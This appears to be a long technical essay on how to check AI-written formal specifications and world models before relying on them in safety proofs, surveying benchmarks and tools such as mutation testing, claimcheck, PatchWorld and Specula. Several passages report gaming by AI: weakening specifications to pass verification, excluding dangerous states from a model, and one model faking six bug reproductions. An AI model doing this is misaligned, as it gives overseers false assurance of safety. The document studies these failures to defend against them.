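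A single witness shows only that the assumptions can hold together. The precondition "the list has exactly one item" has many witnesses but excludes nearly everything that makes sorting hard. Somebody therefore has to list inputs that the precondition must admit. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 350 specification tasks in Lean and compares several ways of scoring the answers. One specification, handwritten for the paper as a demonstration, accepted every correct output in its tests and rejected every wrong one, yet its precondition admitted none of the required inputs. The example shows that tests of the postcondition can miss a faulty precondition, but it isn't evidence of how often models make this mistake.

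In the tank example, the operators could ask for a witness in which a valve fails to close, but no such witness exists if the specification assumes that both valves close.

### Damaging the program or its output

Vacuity checks miss a specification that rules out some incorrect programs but still allows others. *Mutation* measures how much the specification rules out. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, introduces a small fault into each (say, by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to"), and runs the verifier on every copy. If the verifier still accepts a faulty copy, the specification is too weak to rule out that fault.

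One of Misu and colleagues' examples is a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. An AI-written specification for it allows only input characters between "A" and "z" in the standard character order, and requires only that a lower-case letter produce some capital. A program that always returned "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepted the correct program under this specification. When the program was replaced with 33 altered copies, the proof failed for 36% of them. With an exact specification, it failed for 94%. No specification could have reached 100%, because two of the copies behaved just like the original.

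An empty specification scored 9% on the same test, because the verifier sometimes fails on a faulty copy for reasons unrelated to the specification. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of the apparent detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the faulty copy. The rest were timeouts and other verification failures. Mutation can therefore rank specifications reasonably well, but its scores overstate how many faults they rule out. Amster and colleagues also mention a more aggressive check used by AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified code with a language model. AlphaVerus tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification, which guards against a model that weakens its specifications to get its code verified.

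Mutation treats the original program as correct, which is a problem if an AI wrote that too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that repeated its mistake. De Millo and colleagues' point about independence applies here, since a specification that copies a fault can't reveal it.

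Testers can check a specification against known input-output pairs without using the program. Lahiri (2024) developed a way to do this for Dafny specifications that can't be run directly. The tester uses a solver to check that the specification accepts an input with its correct output, and rejects the same input with a changed output. Lahiri later recounted that this exposed a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", which was for finding the common elements of two arrays. The specification required everything in the result to occur in both arrays but didn't require the result to include every shared element, so it accepted an empty list.

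Agarwal and colleagues extend the tests to preconditions, using valid inputs the specification must accept and invalid ones it must reject. The same method would work for a safety specification. Without running the plant, operators could write down a few dozen histories of the tank, mark each one acceptable or not, and check whether the specification classifies them the same way.

How many defects such tests catch depends on their cases. Wang and colleagues made 943 deliberate changes to contracts and ran their test suites on the results. The suites caught 391 of 394 preconditions that had become too strict, and 334 of 415 postconditions that had become too weak. A suite misses a weakened condition if none of its cases depends on that condition. In one task, the suite missed the deletion of the clause N > 0 because every invalid input it contained also broke another rule. Of the AI-written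 contracts that passed all their tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Test results also help an AI write better specifications. When Misu and colleagues let Codex see its scores on one set of tests, the share of its specifications that were adequate on a separate, hidden set rose from 60% to 75% for the first group of methods and from 25% to 41% for the second group. Keeping one set hidden matters even more with an untrusted AI, because it could otherwise write a specification that classifies the test cases correctly but gets other cases wrong.

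### Translating the specification back into English

Testing a specification requires somebody to supply the cases. Asking a language model whether the specification matches the requirement takes less work, but Agarwal and colleagues found this check unreliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Amster and colleagues suspect that a model that has seen a requirement, such as sorting a list, tends to conclude that the specification matches it even when the specification does not. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first receives only the formal specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. The second, the judge, receives only this description and the original requirement, and decides whether the two express the same guarantee.

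In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The Dafny contract has the right form but a wrong index, so it specifies removing the last element instead. The first model, which had not seen the requirement, described the contract in English as saying that the result contains all elements except the last. This gave the judge a description that plainly contradicted the requirement.

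Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each consisting of an English requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are 362 Dafny contracts for textbook programs and 2,872 theorem statements from mathematics competitions (1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq). In 1,380 pairs the two sides disagree, usually because somebody altered one of them. Dafny still verifies all 182 of the defective Dafny pairs.

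A judge could score well on benchmarks like this just by noticing which texts look edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues rewrote 1,029 of the faithful texts without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a double negation. For Dafny and Lean, they kept a rewrite only if the computer could prove it equivalent to the original.

The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the percentage of defective pairs it rejects. Guessing gives a score of 50. Because claimcheck's judge gets a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches, the comparison includes a single call with the same list.

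| Method | Judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| Single call | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
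| Single call with the list | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 |

With Sonnet as the judge, claimcheck scores 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain single call and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the single call with the list, but most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. The share of defects caught rises from 92.3% with the list to 94.5% with claimcheck on Dafny, but falls from 95.9% to 88.4% on Lean, where claimcheck misses nearly three times as many defects. Missed defects matter more than false alarms when checking a safety specification, so the single call with the list is the better choice on Lean.

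Amster and colleagues also changed one part of the tool at a time. Removing the translation step lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points compared with the version whose judge sees the formal text. Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points and the share of defects the judge caught by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which is consistent with the suspicion that seeing the requirement biases the translation. Showing the judge the formal text lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Leaving some of the benchmark's own rewrites off the list changed the score by less than a point, so the list was not serving as an answer key.

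The benefit shrinks as the judge gets stronger. When the judge also sees the formal text, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over a plain single call, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 0.6 to 3.9. Compared with a single call with the list, Gemini's result changed by less than a point in either direction. A stronger model may be better at reading what is there instead of what it expects, or the benchmark may be too easy to show a difference at high scores. In the Isabelle part, 92% of the defective statements simply negate the right one, and all the texts are short.

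Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, Mathesis, which used Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people. There the round trip through English scored 0.65 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while the direct comparison scored 0.85.

Suppose one specification in ten is defective, about the share that Bursuc and colleagues found too weak. Even in the best case, at claimcheck's Dafny rates, roughly one in 150 of the specifications that pass would still be defective. The specification alone would then make δ, the probability of a false premise, about 0.7%, which is more than 3,000 times the limit in the two-valve example.

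### Requirements nobody wrote down

Every check that looks for more than vacuity compares the specification with a program, a set of examples or an English text. If the specification and all of these omit a requirement, no comparison will reveal the omission. Amster and colleagues encountered this problem when they built their benchmark. One class of faulty examples in their source material weakens the English description and the contract together, so the two often agree although both are wrong. The researchers left out all 60 of these examples because they could not label them by rule.

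A written requirement can also be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user wants 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants 1, 3, 4 because they meant to drop every number that occurs more than once. A specification for either reading matches the request, so a judge that compares the specification with the request cannot detect that the user meant the other reading.

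Rebuilding a program from its specification exposes some of the specification's omissions, but it can't reveal requirements that the program's author never thought of. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) have one AI write a plain-English specification of a finished program and a second AI rebuild the program from that text alone. In one case they also had an AI rebuild a program from the developer's own summary, which didn't distinguish a failed read from a failed deletion. The rebuilt program didn't distinguish them either, and it met only 3 of 12 conditions drawn from the original work.

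The remaining option is to ask the user, but it is hard to know what to ask. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The tank's operators could similarly collect several filling schedules that meet the specification and look at where they differ. But if all of those schedules happen to leave enough water for the fire hoses, the operators won't learn from the comparison that the specification also allows schedules that don't.

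## Defects in AI-written world models

Researchers can check a world model by comparing its predictions with recordings of what happened, whereas only people can correct a specification that misstates what they want. Researchers have made this comparison mostly for games and software, where recordings are easy to collect. The best AI systems now write good models of some games and software, but the comparison is weakest for rare, dangerous events, which matter most to a safety proof.

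### Forms of explicit model

The simplest explicit model is an ordinary program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. A planning-domain description lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For example, a valve must be closed before it can be opened, and it is open afterwards. A probabilistic program also gives each outcome a probability. A formal model of software lists every step the running system may take. A model checker, which explores the states a model can reach, can then search the model for violations.

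*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early agent that writes its world model as a Python program. The program must fit what the agent has seen and be optimistic about the reward the agent can still earn. Optimism suits an agent that explores, because it can try a promising action and revise the program if the reward doesn't appear. It is a defect in a model meant for a safety proof, because acting on a wrong prediction could cause an accident.

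Later systems use the other forms. TheoryCoder, described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), combines a planning-domain description for the broad steps with Python functions for the details. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that language models write probabilistic programs in PRISM, a language that existing model checkers can read. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

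### From observations to a program

Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, developed a successor to WorldCoder for environments that show the agent only text, such as a simulated house where a closed drawer may hide an apple. Because part of the state is hidden, the program keeps a belief b about it. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, three functions run in turn:

- b′ = f(b, a) predicts the new state.
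- ô = r(b′, a) describes what the agent should now see.
- b″ = g(b′, o) corrects the belief using what the agent did see.

A language model writes and revises these functions as follows:

1. A script sorts recorded transitions by type of action and outcome, and picks up to 60 that include failures as well as successes.
2. The language model reads the examples and writes a complete Python program.
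3. A validator replays a separate set of recordings through the program. Each wrong prediction becomes a counterexample.
4. The language model receives the program, a summary of the main problem and the 16 highest-priority counterexamples, and writes a replacement. In a maze, the problem might be that the program forgets which walls are visible after a blocked move.
5. The system keeps the replacement only if it lowers the error score on the whole replay set. It then repeats the process from step 3 until no errors remain, no candidate improves the score or the budget runs out.

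Repair removed 78.6% of the replay errors with the strongest of three language models and 11.8% with the weakest. When Bai and colleagues skipped the selection of examples in step 1, the examples showed too few failures, so an agent that used the program to choose its actions succeeded in 60.0% of its tasks instead of 72.9%. An AI that learned from a chemical plant's logs would have the same difficulty, because nearly every recorded day is normal.

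PatchWorld's programs predict exactly one outcome for each action. The pump model from earlier allowed a range of temperatures, and the proof covered all of them. A proof about a PatchWorld program would cover only a single future, and it would not apply to what actually happens if any prediction were wrong. To get a proof that covers a range of outcomes, someone would first have to widen each prediction into a set of possible outcomes.

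### Formal models of real software

Formal models of software are closer to what a safety proof needs because they can allow many outcomes. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, gave AI systems the source code of eleven real systems, from a simple lock in an operating system to the software that keeps copies of a database consistent. The AI had to model each one in TLA+, Lamport's language for systems in which many things happen at once. The benchmark scores four things:

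- *Syntax*: whether the model is valid TLA+.
- *Runtime*: how much of it a model checker can execute without errors.
- *Conformance*: whether the model allows what the real system did. Researchers record the system, cut the recording into steps (state before, action, state after) and test each step.
- *Invariants*: whether the model satisfies properties that the real system should have, such as that two threads never hold the same lock.

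In the chain R ⊆ M ⊆ S, conformance tests a sample of the first link and the invariants test the second.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's team, gives May 2026 scores for leading language models. In July the same group published a specialised agent. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares this agent with an ordinary coding agent on five other systems.

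| Who wrote the models | Source | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | SIGOPS | near 100% | 30–92% | about 46% | about 41% |
| Coding agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | Cheng, Su and colleagues | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| The same agent with TLA+ tools | Cheng, Su and colleagues | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | Cheng, Su and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
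| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cheng, Su and colleagues | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

The two sources tested different systems, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. But SIGOPS reports that Specula also gets full marks for conformance and invariants on SysMoBench's own tasks.

Language models on their own tend to reproduce textbook descriptions of a system instead of modeling its actual code. When Cheng, Su and colleagues asked Claude to model the database Etcd, which uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies consistent, Claude produced valid TLA+ that closely resembled the model in the appendix of the Raft paper but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specula does better because it keeps comparing its model with the running program. The team ran it on 48 systems, and it had to repair its model of every one.

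A world model can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong about the system it describes. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four versions of Claude model an operating-system lock in JavaScript. All four programs ran without errors and satisfied all three invariants, but the lock in Claude Haiku 4.5's program rejected every request and never left its initial state. Two threads could never hold it at once because no thread could take it at all. Replaying 28 recorded steps exposed the fault, although the program still matched the six steps in which nothing changed.

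A similar effect may partly explain why AI-written models in the 2025 tests violated 8.3% of safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, but 41.9% of liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. Cheng, Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to weak reasoning about time, but models in which too little happens would produce the same pattern.

Haiku's failure came largely from the elaborate format Dubray required. When Dubray asked only for a function from state and action to next state, all 20 attempts at the lock passed every test, as did all 20 at a distributed lock service. Etcd's version of Raft was much harder. None of 20 first attempts passed every test, but six did after one round of feedback. After feedback, three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's five rewrites fixed the errors it had been shown but broke much that had worked, and one fell from 95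 correct steps out of 97 to 59. PatchWorld's rule of scoring each replacement on the whole replay set would have rejected that rewrite.

### Optimistic and cautious errors

An error's effect on a proof depends on its direction. For a given output, let p_R be the real probability of violating the specification and p_M the highest probability that the model allows. The verifier proves that p_M ≤ ε. An *optimistic* error makes p_M lower than p_R, so the real risk can exceed the proved bound. A *cautious* error makes p_M higher than p_R, so the bound still holds, but the verifier may reject good plans.

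One AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a service that helps servers coordinate, contained errors of both kinds. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes over several rounds. When a real server receives a message from a later round, it advances its own round counter and then handles the message. Claude Sonnet merged the two steps into one condition that made the server ignore the message. This removed states that the real system enters in every election, so a proof about the model would not cover them.

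In the same model, a server kept a peer's old vote when a new one arrived, whereas the real server replaces it. SIGOPS gives this as an example of a model entering states that the real system never reaches. Adding those states alone would have made the model cautious, but it also omitted the correct state, in which only the new vote remains.

Benchmarks sometimes penalise world models for allowing extra behaviours, even when the models are sound. Dubray tested a deliberately loose model of the lock, in which any thread could end up holding it after a request. The model allowed all 28 recorded steps, but only 11 passed a stricter test that required the recorded outcome to be the only possible one. The stricter test is sensible for judging whether an AI understood the code, but it would fail many sound overapproximations.

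People who look for bugs also want a different kind of model from people who want a proof. Specula makes small models that leave out most behaviour so that it can search the rest deeply. It found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, 200 by model checking and the rest by reading and modelling the code. One of its small models sets the permitted number of crashes to zero. Any violation found in that model is also a violation in the full model, which is enough for someone looking for bugs. But finding no violation there is no evidence about what happens after a crash.

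An AI can also introduce optimistic errors when it revises its model. The model must allow everything in the recordings and satisfy the safety requirement, but the AI can remove a violation by ruling out the state in which it occurs. If no recording contains the dangerous behaviour, the AI can exclude that behaviour and still pass both tests. Cheng, Su and colleagues expect replay to catch a model that wrongly excludes a dangerous state, but replay can do so only if some recording reaches that state.

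As another defence, Specula recreates each suspected violation in the real program. This worked well with Claude Opus 4.8, but the weaker Sonnet 4.6 faked six reproductions by inserting illegal states into the running system. A model of a chemical tank would depend much more on recordings of the tank, because engineers can't make it overflow as often as they like, the way they can force a program into a deadlock on a spare machine.

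Delgrange suggests using successful verification as a reward when training the language model that writes the world models. On its own, this reward would favour world models in which danger cannot occur, but Delgrange's loop also collects new experience, which should correct some mistakes.

### Which way each defect pushes the bound

| Defect | The bound is too optimistic if | The bound is too cautious if |
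|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | The variable raises the risk in conditions that the plan makes common | The variable represents a reliable safeguard |
| False independence | Harm requires several failures that tend to happen together | Harm requires only one of those failures |
| Merged states | The merged state behaves like the safer of the two | The merged state can do whatever either could |
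| Range too narrow | The missing values include the worst case | Never, for a worst-case bound |
| Action left out | The action can cause harm | The action reliably prevents harm |
| People too predictable | The model relies on them to do the right thing | The model has them always make the worst mistake |

A model that omits a variable can make wrong predictions even if it is right on average. Suppose a pump's seal fails on 1% of hot days and never on cool ones, and one day in ten is hot. A model without temperature puts the daily risk at 0.1%, which matches the records. If an AI then schedules all the pumping for hot days, perhaps because solar power is cheap, the risk on each of those days is ten times what the model predicts. Other omissions are harmless. For example, Specula left the hash function out of its model of a hash map because the function didn't affect any of the properties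 being checked.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is much worse when harm requires every component to fail than when one failure is enough. The tank overflows only if both valves fail, and a common cause made that about 50 times as likely as the model predicted. By contrast, suppose two pumps each fail with probability 1%, and either failure causes harm. The probability of harm is 1.99% if the failures are independent and 1% if the pumps always fail together, so wrongly assuming independence overstates the risk by less than a factor of two. This defect most threatens backup systems, because their purpose is to ensure that one failure does no harm.

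Merging states is unavoidable, since no model can track everything. In Raft, a server sometimes has to check an entry in the middle of its log. A model that records only the log's length and last entry merges logs that differ only in the middle. The sound solution is to allow both results of the check or, if the model has probabilities, to use the higher of the two risks. Averaging them would understate the risk whenever the system was in the more dangerous state.

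A range that is too narrow either leaves a worst-case bound unchanged or makes it less cautious, because removing values from a set cannot raise its maximum. An AI that takes its ranges from logs will tend to stop at the largest value recorded. Even for the simple lock, Dubray's recordings covered only 8 of the 18 possible combinations of state and request.

A world model is optimistic if it leaves out a fault or mistake, such as a crash or an operator opening the wrong valve. Leaving out a tank drain that always opens at a certain level makes the model cautious. If opening the drain is optional, leaving it out doesn't change the worst case, in which nobody opens it.

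A model of the tank might state that an operator always answers the high-level alarm and shuts off the flow in time. Overflow would then be impossible in the model, however bad the valves were. If the model instead let the operator do anything, the verifier probably couldn't prove that the tank won't overflow. A useful model needs an assumption between these extremes, such as an upper limit on how often operators miss the alarm, and somebody has to find out that limit for tired operators on a night shift.

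Software models can contain a similar assumption about other machines. Four of the five Raft models by Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, matched all 97 recorded steps but let a server mark log entries as final without checking that it had them. The reason given in a code comment was that a leader never sends a number that is too high. This is true of a leader that follows the protocol, and every leader in the recordings did. The checker found the problem only because it also tried messages that the protocol forbids.

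These benchmarks can't measure how often AI wrongly assumes that events are independent or models people as too predictable. SysMoBench's models contain no failure probabilities or human operators.

### Black-box simulators and predictive accuracy

A trained neural network can also serve as the world model. It is a mathematical function, so a verifier could in principle prove things about it, but an auditor cannot read its assumptions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey, describes what different designs can hide. MuZero, which plans by searching ahead, learns only what helps it earn reward, so it may omit facts that matter for safety. Models that generate video can look realistic while getting the physics wrong. If one network both predicts the future and scores the plan, a single error can affect both.

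Developers usually defend such simulators by citing their predictive accuracy, but accuracy is an average over the situations in the test data. If a valve fails once in a thousand demands, a simulator that always predicts success is 99.9% accurate, yet it puts the probability of failure at zero. A verifier could use that simulator to prove any upper bound on the risk from the valve, however low.

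Errors can also be concentrated where data is scarce. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse mostly by using the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. If the shortcut makes up 0.1% of the test data, a model with 99.9% accuracy could be wrong about every trip through it. Delgrange would have the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data.

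A planner makes this worse because it searches for actions that look good in the model, and an action can look good because the model is wrong about it. The robot may choose the shortcut because its model contains no forklifts. Once it does, the shortcut makes up far more than 0.1% of its trips, and the accuracy measured beforehand no longer applies.

A world model that predicts observations more accurately can be less useful for choosing actions, as PatchWorld's experiments show. The most accurate predictor that Bai and colleagues tested was a neural network, which scored 0.85 on a measure of word overlap with the real observations. Agents that used it to choose actions succeeded in 63.5% of their tasks, the lowest rate of any method. Agents using a PatchWorld program that scored 0.57 had the highest rate, 76.4%. Much of the text in an observation stays the same whatever the agent does,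 so a model can predict most of the words and still fail to distinguish good actions from bad ones. A safety proof also depends on the model making that distinction, though these experiments measured task success, not safety.

Even an explicit model, written as a readable program, can match every recording and still mispredict the result of a plan that nobody has tried.

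## Reducing what the AI writes

The most direct answer to the objection is to take the safety specification and the world model from people, from existing tests and standards, or from models that engineers already use, rather than from the AI. An untrusted AI can still write the system and the proof, since a checker will catch a bad proof whoever wrote it. Necula and Lee's scheme worked this way, with the operating system setting the policy. In 2026 several teams divided the work the same way for widely used software, and it worked very well, but only for a fairly narrow kind of claim.

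### Specifications that people write

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) builds a safety strategy on this idea. Developers would use their most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary software, then deploy the software rather than the networks. For each program, a person writes the formal specification, the AI writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and the person runs a proof checker, which Tegmark says takes 300 lines of Python. On the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, AI systems at the time succeeded on 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and they have improved greatly since. The benchmark contains some weak specifications, so some of the successes probably proved too little.

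Tegmark gives the example of a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask the algorithm's inventor for code they could verify, rather than ask the inventor to steer the rocket. But proving that the rocket will arrive requires a model of its engines and the atmosphere, as well as a definition of arriving. In the chain R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ G, a human-written specification helps establish that S ⊆ G, but not that R ⊆ M.

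A few specifications need no world model because they concern only the AI's output. Whether "the schedule never calls for more than two cubic metres of water in an hour" is true depends only on the schedule, not on whether the valves work. Dalrymple and colleagues put guarantees of this kind at the top of their scale. "The tank never overflows" also depends on the tank, but engineers can sometimes substitute the first requirement for it if they have worked out that the tank's drain can carry away two cubic metres an hour. The AI then supplies no premises, but the engineers have to do the modelling themselves, and the substitute requirement rules out every safe schedule that briefly exceeds the limit.

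### Turning existing tests into theorems

Most software has no formal specification, but a lot of it has fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the functions under test. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. However long the tests run, they can only sample the possible inputs, because there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million inputs under 64 megabytes.

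Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification startup, in which Claude replaced this sampling with proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarises the method, which went roughly as follows:

1. Compile the fuzz test and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
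2. Convert the test's expected outcome into a theorem: for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.
4. Have Rocq's kernel, its small trusted checker, check the proof against the theorem.

In a few weeks Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

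The project largely avoids the specification gap because Claude did not decide what the libraries should do. Almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and the existing tests determine how it is called. Some fuzz tests also contain assertions, for example that compressing then decompressing a file returns the original, and the theorem covers those too. If the conversion in step 2 is right, Claude can't make its task easier by weakening the requirement.

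Claude could still make the task easier by changing the program. A library that rejected every input with an error message would never crash, so the theorem would be true of it. When Claude patched a library before proving the theorem, someone needs to check that the patched version still works as intended. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, where this problem doesn't arise.

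The world model in these proofs describes a RISC-V processor and how Linux treats a running program. It covers few of the conditions in which people use the libraries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run them on other processors and with a different standard C library.

| The proof assumes | The guarantee leaves out |
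|---|---|
| A RISC-V processor | x86 and ARM processors, which most people use |
| The C library musl, built into the program | The C library glibc, which most programs load when they start |
| A single thread | Faults that arise when threads interact |
| An input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| A fixed memory budget | Other amounts of memory |
| Hardware that behaves as described | Hardware malfunctions |
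| One of the 239 entry points | Functions that no entry point calls |

Strictly speaking, the theorems do not cover the copies of libexpat on people's laptops. The bug fixes still apply to those copies because they run the same source code.

People have to review the theorems, the models of the processor and of Linux, and the conditions in the table, but they don't have to read the 180 million lines. Anthropic is releasing previously unpublished trusted components and the specifications of targets that Claude failed to prove, and it has invited outsiders to verify the work.

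### Standards and shared models

A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Ruling that out requires a specification of the right answers, which a standards body has already published for some software. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code meets RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. AppleInsider reports that Apple similarly checks its code for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers against the official specifications of NIST, the US standards institute.

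A standard suits this purpose because its authors wrote it without knowing what the AI would later have to prove. It meets De Millo and colleagues' condition that the specification and the program have independent origins. But most standards are in prose and pseudocode, so somebody has to translate them, and if an AI does, it is again writing the specification and can get it wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. An AI had to translate into Lean the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim has a vacuous proof.

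Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes two precautions against errors in translating the standard into Lean. The Lean specification follows the standard's structure wherever possible, loop for loop, so that reviewers can compare the two. It is also executable, so the team can run it on official test vectors, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs.

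World models can come from a shared source too. RISC-V has an official formal description in Sail, a language for describing processors. The Ethereum Foundation discusses a project that used Lean to verify the core of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that runs RISC-V programs, against this description. An error in the description affects everyone who relies on it, so it has had many more chances to be noticed than an error in a model that an AI wrote last week for a single proof.

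Proofs about compiled programs also need fewer premises than proofs about source code. Leip points out that they don't require a model of the programming language or an assumption that the compiler has no bugs. They avoid the limitation of de Moura's zlib example, where the proof covered an AI's Lean version of the library rather than the C original. For proofs about source code, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with a tool that follows fixed rules, because correcting a rule corrects every translation that used it.

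Leip's team is extending the method to x86, which is far more common than RISC-V but also much messier. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl's RISC-V version and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the team's x86 processor. The team has proved how one complete x86 program behaves from start to exit, but the proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that certain memory requests to Linux always succeed, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins.

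Even software doesn't always come with a ready-made specification. Python, for example, has no precise written definition, so in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second AI agent has accepted 4,071 functions so far. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt memory. But like any specification taken from a program, a faithful translation also reproduces the program's bugs.

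Anthropic and Theorem encountered the same gap when Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python. Claude proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how CPython behaves, but there was no standard to check that account against. So the interpreter was tested against CPython itself on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the differences in the remaining programs, roughly 850, were known edge cases.

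### How much people have left to read

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Its agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, or 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need six or seven working weeks to read the specifications and model, and more than 30 years to read the proofs. The AI also helped write the specifications, under human guidance, but the system accepted proofs only against the approved version.

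The ratio should improve as a project grows. Let A be the length of the shared machine model, s the length of the statement about one program, and n the number of programs. The premises then come to

A + n × s

lines. Engineers have to validate A only once, however many programs they verify. In the Anthropic and Theorem project n was 239, and the requirement was much the same every time, whereas each program needed hundreds of thousands of lines of new proof.

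Short premises can still be hard to get right. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, calls the trusted part of such projects "still huge" because it includes models of both the processor and Linux. Keles also thinks an older safeguard is failing. When researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, others could assume the theorem was not trivial, because the work was so laborious that the researchers' reputations depended on it. Peers reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, which is too much for peers to scrutinize in that way. Keles would drop the phrase and have people name the property they proved.

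### Bugs in software that people had verified

Premises written by people can also be false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that spread work across several computers. Expert researchers had written the specifications and proved the code correct, but code review and testing still revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

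The bugs came from false assumptions. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the researchers had proved correct. This is encouraging in one respect, because testers know where to look. A testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at these weak points could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

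*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent case that fits the same pattern. Fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it didn't cover the runtime.

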